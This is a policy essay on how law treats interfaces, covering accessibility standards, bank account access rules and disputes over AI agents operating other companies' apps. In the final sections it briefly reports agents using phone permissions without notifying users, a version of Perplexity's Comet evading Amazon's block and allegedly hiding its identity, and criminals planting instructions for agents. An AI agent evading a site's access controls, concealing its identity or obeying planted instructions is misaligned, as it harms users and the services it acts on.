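Like FINRA's last safeguard, accessibility law starts by requiring a result, which is that websites, software and machines work for disabled people. Legislators have often paired this general duty with a detailed technical standard, much as Koops suggested for information technology in general. In the United States, private businesses have the duty for their websites but no technical standard, so they can be compared with cases where both exist.

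### From product types to functions

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to give disabled people, both employees and members of the public, access to information comparable to everyone else's, unless this would be an undue burden. The Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical standards. The first version, from 2000, grouped most requirements by product type, with separate lists for software, websites, telecommunications products, self-contained machines, and desktop and portable computers.

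The lists became hard to apply once a single device, such as a smartphone, could make calls, run software and open web pages. The Access Board's *Preamble to the Final Rule* (2017) gives the spread of multifunction devices as a main reason for abandoning the product-based approach. A 41-member advisory committee had recommended the change in 2008. It wanted standards clear enough for companies to follow, but warned that fixed checklists would "stifle innovation" and delay new technology for disabled people.

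Some agencies also applied the old standards to the wrong products. The standards required software to work with assistive technology, such as screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind people. These agencies thought the requirement applied to the assistive technology itself, and this delayed purchases for disabled employees. The 2017 revision explicitly exempts assistive technology.

The revision attaches most requirements to functions. Its rules on two-way voice calls, for example, apply to any product that offers them, whether it is a desk phone or a laptop. It also has outcome-based criteria, such as providing at least one way to operate a product without sight. These apply only when the technical requirements do not cover a feature, or when a manufacturer wants to use an alternative design. A feature that nobody foresaw must therefore still be accessible. A law that sorted agents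 by interface would have the smartphone problem from the start, because many agents already use several interfaces.

The Board kept some distinctions between technologies. Hardware has its own chapter, because only a physical machine can have a button out of reach. But for software and documents, the Board adopted rules written for the web, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0. An industry working group had checked whether the 38 criteria the Board wanted to use would make sense outside a browser. It found that 26 applied as written and 8 applied once terms such as "web page" were replaced. The other 4 referred to sets of web pages, and the Board exempted software and documents from those 4.

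Of 38 rules written for one interface, 34 applied to others almost unchanged. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a common rule for several interfaces, but all 38 concern things that a person perceives and operates. A rule for agents would have to cover a wider range, from screens to scripts and robot arms.

The revision took more than a decade. The Access Board set up its committee in 2006, published drafts in 2010, 2011 and 2015, and required agencies to comply from January 2018. The most common comment on the 2015 draft was that it was overdue. The Board expected the new standards to cost agencies about $173 million a year and put the measurable benefits at $72 million, but argued that much of the benefit, such as greater equality and dignity, could not be measured in money.

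### One picture, four layers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes WCAG. Its four principles are that content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. "Robust" means that different programs, including assistive technology, can interpret the content reliably. Each principle has guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria that a tester can check. The criteria have three levels, and laws usually require the first two, A and AA. W3C also publishes techniques for meeting the criteria, but developers may use others.

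Suppose the heating control panel is a web page that shows a picture of a flame while boiler 2 is running. A manager who uses a screen reader needs the same information in words.

| Layer | How it applies to the flame |
|---|---|
| Principle: perceivable | The manager must be able to perceive what the picture conveys |
| Guideline 1.1: text alternatives | The picture needs an equivalent in text |
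| Success criterion 1.1.1, level A | The text must serve the same purpose as the picture |
| Technique | The developer writes "Boiler 2 is on" in the image's "alt" attribute, a field in the page's code |

The file name "flame2.png" would fail as a text alternative because it doesn't tell the manager whether the boiler is running. If the words "Boiler 2 is on" already appear beside the flame, the picture is decorative, and the developer can leave the alt attribute empty so the screen reader skips it.

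A phone app has no "alt" attribute, so its developer would attach the description through the operating system's accessibility functions, which some AI agents also use to read apps. This is a different technique for meeting the same criterion. If W3C had written the attribute into the criterion, the rule would have been interface-specific and useless for apps.

The criterion still requires judgement. A program can detect that a description is missing, but a tester has to know what the flame is for to judge whether "flame" is an adequate description. The layers therefore reduce the vagueness of the general duty but don't eliminate it.

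Rewriting a standard as law can also make it vaguer. In its 2010 draft, the Access Board rewrote the WCAG criteria in regulatory language, and commenters complained that the new wording created ambiguities. The final rule refers to WCAG 2.0 instead. A few commenters, mostly from industry, wanted the criteria written out in the rule because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the whole standard as a single item on a checklist.

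### Europe's voluntary standard

The European Accessibility Act, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), applies to a list of products and services that includes computers, smartphones, cash machines, e-books, online shops and consumer banking. The duty it imposes is functional. According to the Directive's introduction, the requirements should be general objectives, but precise enough to bind companies and let authorities assess compliance.

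An online shop that sells thermostats must therefore make its product pictures perceivable to blind customers, but the Directive does not mention "alt" attributes or name a version of WCAG. Those details come from EN 301 549, a standard by three European standards bodies. The contents list of a draft, ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), begins with user needs such as "usage without vision" and "usage with limited reach", followed by chapters on features such as video and hardware. For web pages, the standard adopts the WCAG criteria, including the one on text alternatives.

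The standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to show that the result meets the Directive. If the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it has met the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*, and EU machine safety law works in a similar way. The arrangement is close to the optional list of approved technologies that Maxwell and Bourreau suggested.

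The duty and its supporting standard do not always arrive together. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/882*, member states had to apply the Act from 28 June 2025. The version of EN 301 549 then available dated from 2021, and iTeh Standards' *EN 301549:2021* (2021) lists it as a harmonised standard under an earlier directive on public-sector websites. The National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish public body, describes version 4.1.1, published on 2 September 2026, as the first developed specifically with the Act in mind. It expects the Commission to cite the new version on 16 December 2026, almost eighteen months after companies had to comply. Companies could still use the old version to support a claim of compliance, but it matched the Act less closely.

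The European Union lets the Commission issue its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail to agree or take too long. It also limits the duty where compliance would be a disproportionate burden. A company that relies on this exception must document its reasons, and a lack of time or knowledge does not count. The smallest service companies are fully exempt, because even assessing the burden would be too much for them.

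### A named version for American governments

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people in their services. In April 2024 the Department of Justice added a technical rule that requires their websites and mobile apps to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1 at level AA. Whether this rule applies depends on the channel, so it covers a county's website but not its telephone line. The ADA's general duty not to discriminate covers both.

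Governments with at least 50,000 residents were due to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both of the rule's deadlines by a year. Jenkins and Vu (2026) report a similar extension for organisations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In December 2026 the position was as follows:

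| Law | Who must comply | WCAG version | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | Federal agencies | 2.0 | Since January 2018 |
| ADA, Title II rule | State and local governments with at least 50,000 residents | 2.1 | 26 April 2027 |
| ADA, Title II rule | Smaller governments and special districts | 2.1 | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS rule | Funding recipients with 15 or more employees | 2.1 | 11 May 2027 |
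| European Accessibility Act | Providers of listed products and services | None named; EN 301 549 is moving from 2.1 to 2.2 | Since June 2025, with some later dates |

The Department said it delayed the deadline because many governments lacked money and staff, and because it had overestimated how much technology would help them. It also said generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. The Department estimated that waiting a year would save $2.8 billion over ten years. About $1 billion of this comes from paying the large initial cost later, and the rest from having one year less of running costs in the same ten-year period. The Department was unable to estimate what disabled people would lose during the delay.

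The Department also objected to the layers themselves, arguing that explanatory pages linked from the standard alter the requirements without giving governments proper notice. The rule fixes the June 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, but W3C can change the linked pages at any time. The Department cites the criterion on text alternatives, whose two support pages W3C last updated in September 2025.

This overstates the problem, because W3C presents the pages as guidance and the criterion itself has not changed. A description of the flame that was correct in 2018 is still correct. Even so, new guidance could influence how a tester or judge interprets "equivalent purpose", and a small town may not know which pages are binding. The Department's stronger example is the banner on the official 2018 text, which reads "This version is outdated!" A legislature could avoid much of this confusion by stating that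 techniques are optional and that following an archived set is sufficient.

W3C published WCAG 2.2 in October 2023, six months before the Department adopted 2.1, and by the new deadline in 2027 the required version will be almost nine years old. Levels A and AA had 38 criteria in version 2.0, 50 in 2.1 and 55 in 2.2. A government can therefore comply with 2.1 and still have buttons too small for someone with a hand tremor, a problem that a criterion in 2.2 addresses. The main weakness of an ageing version is that it omits newer barriers, but its existing criteria remain useful. The rule lets governments use other methods that give equal or better access, so they may adopt newer practices before the law requires them.

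The named version of the standard may change again. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice is looking for ways to lower the cost of compliance. The National Federation of the Blind has sued over the delays. According to Jenkins and Vu, the Federation argues that the two departments had no good reason to skip public consultation and that the Department of Justice did not seriously consider the effects of delay. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

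### A duty without a standard

Title III of the ADA forbids private businesses from discriminating in "places of public accommodation". The 1990 statute lists twelve kinds, such as restaurants, shops and cinemas, and does not mention websites. The Department of Justice began work on web rules for governments and businesses in 2010, withdrew the project in 2017, and later revived only the part on governments. Courts have had to decide whether Title III covers a website and what makes it accessible.

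In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza*, a blind customer could not order a pizza through the company's website or app with his screen reader. The trial court dismissed his case, reasoning that it would be unfair to enforce a technical standard that the Department had never issued. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that the Act covered the website and app because they connected customers to Domino's restaurants. It also held that the Constitution entitled the company to know that it had a duty, but not to a "blueprint for compliance". The court left open whether the Act would cover a website with no connection to a physical place.

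In 2021 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, ruled the other way in *Gil v. Winn-Dixie*. Juan Carlos Gil could not use a supermarket's website with his screen reader to refill prescriptions or add coupons to his loyalty card. The court held by two votes to one that a website is not a place of public accommodation. It added that the supermarket's website sold nothing and had not kept Gil out of the shops, where he could do both things in person. The court later vacated the decision because the dispute had become moot, so it is not binding. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts had already gone further than *Robles* by allowing a case against Netflix, which had no shops.

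The same inaccessible order form may thus be lawful or unlawful depending on where the customer sues and whether the company also has premises. This distinction between interfaces was unintended. The statute reflects commerce as it was in 1990, much as the European directives Reed examined reflect particular business models, and the courts disagree about how far to extend it.

This kind of uncertainty is expensive. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted 2,452 federal lawsuits over website accessibility in 2024. A technical standard would not end them all, and the Department of Justice expects private lawsuits even under its precise rule for governments. But cases under a standard would mostly concern whether a page meets a criterion, which a company can check before anyone sues. The trial courts in both *Robles* and *Gil* eventually ordered the companies to follow a technical standard, WCAG 2.0,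 years after the companies had built their websites.

### How many websites comply

WebAIM, an accessibility centre at Utah State University, runs automated tests every year on the home pages of a million popular websites. In 2025 it found WCAG failures on 94.8 per cent of them, down from 97.8 per cent in 2019. The share with missing image descriptions fell from 68 to 55.5 per cent over the same period. Automated tests miss many failures, so the true rates are probably higher. The sample includes many sites outside the reach of American and European law, so it is a poor test of any one statute.

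Figures for US federal agencies are closer to such a test, because Section 508 binds them to a fixed version. In 2023 a government-wide assessment by the General Services Administration, based on agencies' own reports, found that less than 30 per cent of their most-viewed electronic content fully complied. By then, agencies had been given more than five years to adapt to the revised standards. For local government, the news site North Country Now (2026) reports similar findings in *Many big-city websites still have accessibility barriers as 2027 deadline nears*. They come from Clym, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in the result.

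These figures do not show what would have happened under a differently drafted law. But a missing image description is among the easiest failures to detect and fix, and W3C has told developers to provide them since 1999. Unclear wording can hardly be the main reason that more than half of popular home pages still lack some of these descriptions. A similarly precise rule on agents' records would also need someone to check the records and a penalty for operators who do not keep them.

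## Bank account access: required interfaces and screen scraping

Accessibility law requires businesses to make their existing interfaces usable. Bank account law in the EU and the United States instead requires banks to provide a channel for other companies' software, and discourages or prohibits that software from posing as the customer on the bank's website. These bank rules are the closest precedent for a law that treats an API and a GUI differently.

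Some of these companies read account data, for example to show a customer's spending across several banks. Others start payments from the accounts. This business, in which customers authorise outside companies to use their accounts, is usually called *open banking*.

### Two ways to read an account

Suppose the facilities manager installs a budgeting app at home. If the app uses *screen scraping*, the manager types their bank username and password into it. The app logs in to the bank's website as the manager, opens the account pages and copies the transactions. It stores the password so it can log in again the next day.

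If the app uses a *dedicated interface*, an API that the bank provides for other companies, it usually sends the manager to the bank's login page. The manager approves access there, and the bank gives the app a token, a string of characters that represents this permission. The app sends the token with every request.

| | Screen scraping | Dedicated interface |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The app holds the manager's password | The app holds a token |
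| Scope of access | Whatever the manager can see or do after logging in | The data and actions that the permission covers |
| Identification | The bank sees the manager's login | The bank sees which company is calling |
| Logging | The bank's log shows a visit by the manager | The log shows the company and its request |
| Revocation | The manager changes the password, which also cuts off other apps that use it | The bank or the app cancels one token |

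The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lists shared passwords and excessive data collection among the inherent risks of screen scraping. Its *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) reports near-universal agreement that safer methods should replace the practice, but also credits screen scraping with the rapid growth of American open banking. A new company could serve customers of thousands of banks without waiting for any of them to build an API.

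### Europe's choice of two interfaces

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) regulates companies according to the service they provide. A company that collects account information or initiates payments for customers must be authorised or registered, whichever interface its software uses. In return, banks must give the company access without requiring a contract, so the banks have no opportunity to charge for that access.

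Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, whose interface rules took effect in September 2019, sets out how this access works. A bank may build a dedicated interface or let other companies use the interface it offers its own customers. Either way, the outside company, unlike a consumer, must identify itself with an eIDAS certificate that states its name, authorisation number and permitted services.

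A dedicated interface must be as available and responsive as the bank's customer interface, and the bank must publish quarterly statistics on both interfaces. The Regulation also forbids obstacles to access. Banks already have strong reasons to keep their own customers' screens working, so tying performance to the customer interface sets a demanding standard without a fixed number. The companies that use the interface also face limits, such as a rule that a budgeting app may refresh its data at most four times in 24 hours without the customer actively requesting it, unless the bank agrees to more.

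### The fallback to the customer's screen

Banks that choose a dedicated interface must also provide a fallback. If five consecutive requests each go unanswered for 30 seconds, the outside company may presume the dedicated interface has failed and use the customer interface until the dedicated one is working properly again. It must still identify itself, take only the data it needs, log what it accesses and justify the switch if its regulator asks.

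The European Banking Authority (EBA) had not included this fallback in its draft of the rules. The European Commission proposed it in May 2017, after financial technology companies objected that banks would control the only way into customers' accounts. A bank with its own budgeting app has little reason to give a competitor a good API, and could let the API break down often. With the fallback, the competitor can still get access during an outage, because the bank has to keep the other route open for its own customers.

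Banks objected that they would have to pay for two systems and keep open an access route they considered insecure. They had wanted the new interfaces to end screen scraping. Under PSD2, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment before it can recover the money from the payment company responsible. The EBA also opposed the Commission's change, citing higher costs and security problems. It doubted that the fallback would improve reliability, since a fault in a bank's central systems could take down both interfaces.

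The final Regulation gave banks a financial incentive to make their dedicated interfaces work well, because doing so could spare them the cost of a fallback. A national regulator must exempt a bank from providing the fallback if its dedicated interface meets the performance rules, has satisfied other companies in testing, and has been widely used for three months, and if the bank fixes faults promptly. If the bank fails the performance or repair condition for more than two weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank then has at most two months to build the fallback.

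The fallback suits outages, which a company can detect with a timer. It is less useful when an interface responds promptly but makes customers log in twice or type in a long account number. The EBA tried to clarify in 2020 what counts as an obstacle. According to the agreed text of PSD2's replacement (Council of the EU, 2026), companies still face "many unjustified obstacles", and both they and supervisors remain unsure what counts as one.

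Not all the differences in the table come from the interface. Under the fallback rule, a company using the customer's screen identifies itself and keeps a log, although the screen does not limit its access as precisely as a token would.

### The American rule has no fallback

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial information in electronic form. The CFPB's 2024 rule requires banks, except certain small ones, to maintain a "developer interface" for companies that consumers authorise. Unlike PSD2, the rule does not give those companies a right to initiate payments.

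According to its text, the rule does not require any particular technology, but a bank cannot comply by letting companies scrape its website. Companies also may not use a consumer's login credentials to reach the developer interface. The rule does not directly forbid companies from scraping, so scraping could continue at the small banks it exempts.

The CFPB's *§ 1033.311 Requirements applicable to developer interface* sets a numerical minimum for performance:

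proper responses ÷ total requests ≥ 99.5 per cent in each calendar month

If an interface receives 2 million requests in a month, up to 10,000 may fail. If requests arrive evenly, this allows about 3.6 hours of unplanned downtime in a 30-day month. Scheduled downtime does not count if the bank gives reasonable notice and keeps it to a reasonable length. A refusal with an explanation can count as a proper response, so the percentage does not measure how often companies get the data they asked for.

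US rules don't give companies the right, as European rules do, to switch to the customer's screen during an outage. According to the online US federal regulations (eCFR), a bank need not supply data while its interface is unavailable, although the outage may breach the performance rule. A regulator can act on any breach later, but the manager's budgeting app has no data during the outage.

The rule also requires the company to tell the consumer what it will collect, obtain signed consent and limit itself to what the service reasonably needs. The company cannot use the data for targeted advertising. Consent lasts at most a year, and if the consumer revokes it through the company, the company must tell the bank.

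One exception complicates the distinction between an API and a screen. It allows a bank's contractor to run the developer interface by logging in to the bank's customer website with consumers' credentials and copying the data. The budgeting company receives the data through an API, even though the contractor obtained it by screen scraping. This lets a bank without modern systems comply, but another company still has the consumer's password.

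### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The American rule is not being enforced, though its first compliance date, 1 April 2026, has passed. Banking groups and a small Kentucky bank sued, and all ten counts of their revised complaint alleged violations of the law on how agencies make rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. The CFPB, under new leadership, decided to reconsider the rule, and Bloom Credit (2026), a company that sells credit-data software, reports that a federal court barred the agency from enforcing it in the meantime.

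The CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review on 6 August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The text does not appear to have been published since. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the proposal's fee provisions.

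The EU's replacement for most of PSD2, the Payment Services Regulation, is further along. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and a committee of the European Parliament approved it by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). In July 2026, Buckingham Capital Consulting (2026) expected final adoption in the fourth quarter. Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after entering into force, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). On that timetable, PSD2 and its Delegated Regulation will govern access until the second half of 2028.

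The new Regulation largely removes the bank's choice of interface. Banks must normally provide a dedicated interface, and other companies must use it. National regulators may exempt some banks, including very small ones. Under the Regulation, screen scraping should "never be performed", but it is defined as access without proper identification. The CFPB defines it by the use of the consumer's credentials. A company that logged in with the customer's password but also presented its own certificate would therefore be scraping under the CFPB's definition but not the Regulation's.

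The ban covers only payment accounts. The European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) excludes savings accounts that cannot send money to third parties or receive it from them. A budgeting app that wants to show the manager's savings has no right under this Regulation to a dedicated interface for them, so it may still have to negotiate with the bank or scrape.

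It is less clear what companies may do during an outage. According to the Regulation's introduction, banks are to restore a failed interface without undue delay, and companies may use a bank's additional interfaces only with its permission. The lawyers Zammit and Savona report that the EBA will write standards on "fallback mechanisms", so protection during outages will partly depend on those standards.

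The Regulation makes two other changes in response to problems under PSD2. It lists prohibited obstacles, which according to Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* include requiring customers to enter account identifiers manually or authenticate more often than necessary. It also requires banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see which companies have continuing access and withdraw that access. The dashboard may not use language that discourages customers from using competitors' services.

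### Use, outages and fees

The CFPB estimates that at least 100 million American consumers had authorised another company to access their accounts by 2022, when no federal rule required banks to provide an API. In Britain, where the competition authority had ordered the nine largest banks to build one, open banking reached 10 million users in July 2024. That is about 15 per cent of the population, compared with about 30 per cent in America. The real gap is probably smaller, because the American figure includes people who gave permission once and may have stopped using the service. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that open banking needs a compulsory API to attract users.

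There are no comparable figures for the EU as a whole. According to the new Regulation's introduction, a "data gap" prevents any effective measurement of use. There also appears to be no public EU-wide record of outages, although individual banks must publish their statistics. Nobody can therefore say how often companies have needed the fallback, or whether the threat of having to build it improved banks' interfaces. The evidence that the interfaces are poor comes mainly from complaints by the companies that use them and from the Commission's review, which also found that PSD2 had fallen short of its aim of increasing competition.

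Fees for data access have become the main dispute in the United States. JPMorgan Chase says charging for data covers the cost of a secure system, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. The bank said in November 2025 that it had signed paid contracts with the intermediaries behind more than 95 per cent of data requests to its systems. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have prohibited such fees. The agency is now considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026).

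Even a small fee for each access could add up. The CFPB estimates that companies accessed or tried to access accounts between 50 and 100 billion times in 2022. At one cent each, that would have cost them $500 million to $1 billion, or up to $10 a year per consumer, which is a lot for a free budgeting app. The EU instead keeps basic access free and lets banks charge under contract for "premium" services, such as scheduling future payments of varying amounts.

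### Who controls the interface

Banks have legitimate reasons to want to control access. The *Open Banking Guidebook* from the ICBA, a community bank trade group, describes the concern that customers may share account details with unsupervised companies with weak security, while banks pay to build the portal. The Consumer Bankers Association (2024) asked that banks be allowed to limit access when repeated requests strain their systems, and to check that companies have followed the authorisation procedure.

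But a bank could use each of these powers against a competitor. Request limits that protect a server can also leave a rival with out-of-date balances, and an extra authorisation check meant to stop fraudsters can make a customer give up. The CFPB acknowledges that banks may withhold data to protect their market position, and that outside companies may collect more than they need. To limit such abuse, the new European Regulation lets banks restrict access for suspected fraud only case by case and with objective evidence, and requires them to apply the same fraud measures to their own payment services.

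Even when the customer consents, access can also depend on who is collecting the data. Section 1033 gives the right to the data to an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB asks whether a representative must have fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer, for example, owes a client. If so, a budgeting company without such duties would lose its right to the data, even if the manager had asked it to collect the data. The developer of an AI agent could be in the same position.

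An AI agent that logs in to a bank's website with the manager's password works much like a screen scraper. Moving it to a dedicated interface would limit its access and show the bank which company was calling, though not whether the caller was an AI agent. A law that required agents to use APIs would also have to require services to provide them, regulate their price and performance, and specify what agents may do when an API fails. Otherwise a service could exclude agents by not offering an API.

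## Agents that operate other companies' apps and websites

Shops and messaging apps, unlike European banks, generally have no duty to offer outside software an API. A developer whose agent needs one of these services can negotiate for access or have the agent use the same screens as the customer. Companies have fought over whether the customer's permission is enough for an agent to use those screens, or whether the company behind the app must agree too. These disputes arose in China, where a phone's built-in agent operated other companies' apps, and in the United States, where an agent in a web browser shopped on Amazon.

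### The Doubao phone

In early December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a limited-edition smartphone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes how the agent worked and why other companies objected.

Suppose the facilities manager asks the phone to order a thermostat from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. The phone sends an image of the screen to ByteDance's servers, a model there works out the next step, and the phone taps the right button. This repeats until the thermostat is in the basket. The agent uses a system-level permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets it insert taps into other apps. ByteDance could get this permission only by working with the phone's manufacturer. Taobao has not given the agent access to an API and cannot tell its taps from the manager's.

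Agents on other phones have used an *accessibility service*, an operating-system function built to let software read the screen and tap for disabled users. Sacks reports that the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones and found that their agents used accessibility permissions without notifying the user. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones switched the permissions off after the task, while others left them on after the agent had hailed a taxi.

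Within days of the Doubao phone's release, many of China's largest apps blocked it, including Taobao, the payment service Alipay, and WeChat, which handles messaging, payments and bookings. WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls. Banks objected that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. When a bank sees a strange transfer, the customer may have made it, the agent may have misread the screen, or a criminal may have planted instructions for the agent to send the money.

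Users worried about privacy too. In a widely shared video, one user found that a bank balance from the phone was visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance's servers process the screenshots without storing them or using them for training, but this does not explain how the balance reached the other devices.

The companies that blocked the phone also had commercial reasons. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, earn money from the time people spend in their apps, and an agent that chooses where to shop takes over part of that business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Alipay has launched a portal through which agents can order food or use financial services, so it apparently objects more to agents it does not control than to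 agents in general. By contrast, the agent on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phone works mainly through APIs that the 200 leading apps have opened to it, although Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads and taps the screen.

### Two standards from one association

The China Software Industry Association, a trade body, published two standards in 2025 that differ on who must agree. *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services* (T/SIA 050-2025) appeared in April, and *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (T/SIA 065-2025) followed in October. Both are voluntary and neither is law. They came before the government's own May 2026 policy on agents.

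| | T/SIA 050 (April 2025) | T/SIA 065 (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those that reach apps through system permissions such as accessibility services (note to 3.2) | Those on phones, computers and wearables that complete tasks with other companies' apps (note to 3.1) |
| Who must agree | The app, then the user (7(b)) | The user; apps should not demand extra authorisation (4.3, 5.3(b)) |
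| Accessibility permissions | Only for disabled people and others who need special assistance (8(c)) | No separate rule; agents request the fewest permissions they need (5.2(b)) |
| Forbidden acts | No list, but apps may refuse unreasonable operations (9(a)) | Acts affecting the user's property or personal safety (4.5, with examples in Annex A) |
| Records | No specific rule | A log of instructions and actions that the user can review (5.4(c)) |

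Clause 7(b) of T/SIA 050 requires *dual authorisation*, meaning that the app and then the user must give permission before the agent may act. Clause 8(d) also bars an operating system from exploiting its privileged position to take an app's data or use its functions before the app has agreed. Taobao could therefore keep the manager's agent out by doing nothing. Clause 9(a) ties an app's refusals to protecting users, but clause 7(b) does not require the app to give a reason for withholding permission in the first place.

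Whether this standard applies depends on the agent's interface. An agent that orders through Taobao's API and has no special system permission falls outside the definition. That gap does little harm, because an API call already needs Taobao's consent. Clause 8(c) has a more serious gap, because it restricts accessibility permissions but not the separate INJECT_EVENTS permission. A phone maker could comply with clause 8(c) and still build the Doubao phone, although the phone would breach clause 8(d). A law that copied only clause 8(c) would restrict independent developers, who depend on accessibility services, but leave phone makers free to give their own agents deeper access.

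T/SIA 065 gives the decision to the user, who must be able to start and stop the agent at any time. It tells app operators not to obstruct this by requiring their own authorisation. But under clause 1 the standard applies to companies that design, develop or operate agents, so a company that only runs an app could argue that the instruction doesn't apply to it.

Clause 5.3 then varies the duties by interface. If an agent works through a standard interface, clause 5.3(a) requires its developer to protect the calls against unauthorised access. If the agent operates an app through system capabilities, as the Doubao phone does, clause 5.3(c) requires informed consent and, for sensitive acts, an on-screen reminder and a way to stop the agent. The sensitive acts listed in Annex B include sending messages, controlling an air conditioner and placing an order without paying for it. The manager would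 therefore see a reminder if the agent ordered the thermostat by tapping, but clause 5.3(a) does not require one if the agent ordered it through a standard interface. An agent that taps may need closer watching because it can misread the screen, but an agent can also order the wrong thermostat through a standard interface.

Clause 4.5 instead restricts actions by their effects. Agents should not do anything that affects the user's property or personal safety, and the examples in Annex A include payments, share trades, password changes, agreeing to terms, unlocking doors and deleting data irreversibly. The agent could put the thermostat in the basket, but the manager would have to pay. This protects against the worst mistakes but also blocks many harmless actions, since the same rule covers a bus fare and a house deposit. Users also have to accept terms in apps so often that the agent would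 keep having to return control to them. It isn't entirely clear that the ban covers payments by API, because clause 4.5 is general but clause 5.3 repeats its principle only for system-level operation.

The April standard supports WeChat's position on the Doubao phone, since WeChat never authorised the agent. The October standard supports ByteDance's position on most tasks and WeChat's on payments. It does not withdraw the April standard, and neither standard lists ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba as a drafter.

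### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the United States, the question of who must agree reached the courts through Comet, the browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. If the manager asks it to buy a thermostat on Amazon, the following happens:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in the manager's browser.
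2. The manager's computer sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click "Add to basket".
4. The Assistant clicks, the browser contacts Amazon, and Amazon returns the next page.

Amazon sued Perplexity to keep its AI agent, Comet, off Amazon's marketplace. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent's identity and claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity answered that passwords stay on the user's device.

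Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon seemed to have a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

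On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continues. She considered the question close but found that the users' permission probably could not replace Amazon's. Her ruling in effect required dual authorisation under American law, from both the user and Amazon. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

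On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside, for reasons set out in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges found that only the user's browser, and not Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. They also decided that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be the one accessing Amazon, because the statute applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced" it may be.

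According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA can lead to prison as well as damages, and on Amazon's theory a shopper who helped Perplexity gain access might commit a crime. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the Californian statute defines access more broadly.

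An injunction also depends on the harm it would prevent or cause. The judges found weak evidence for Amazon's claim that the Assistant might choose a poor price or product, and they found the company's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

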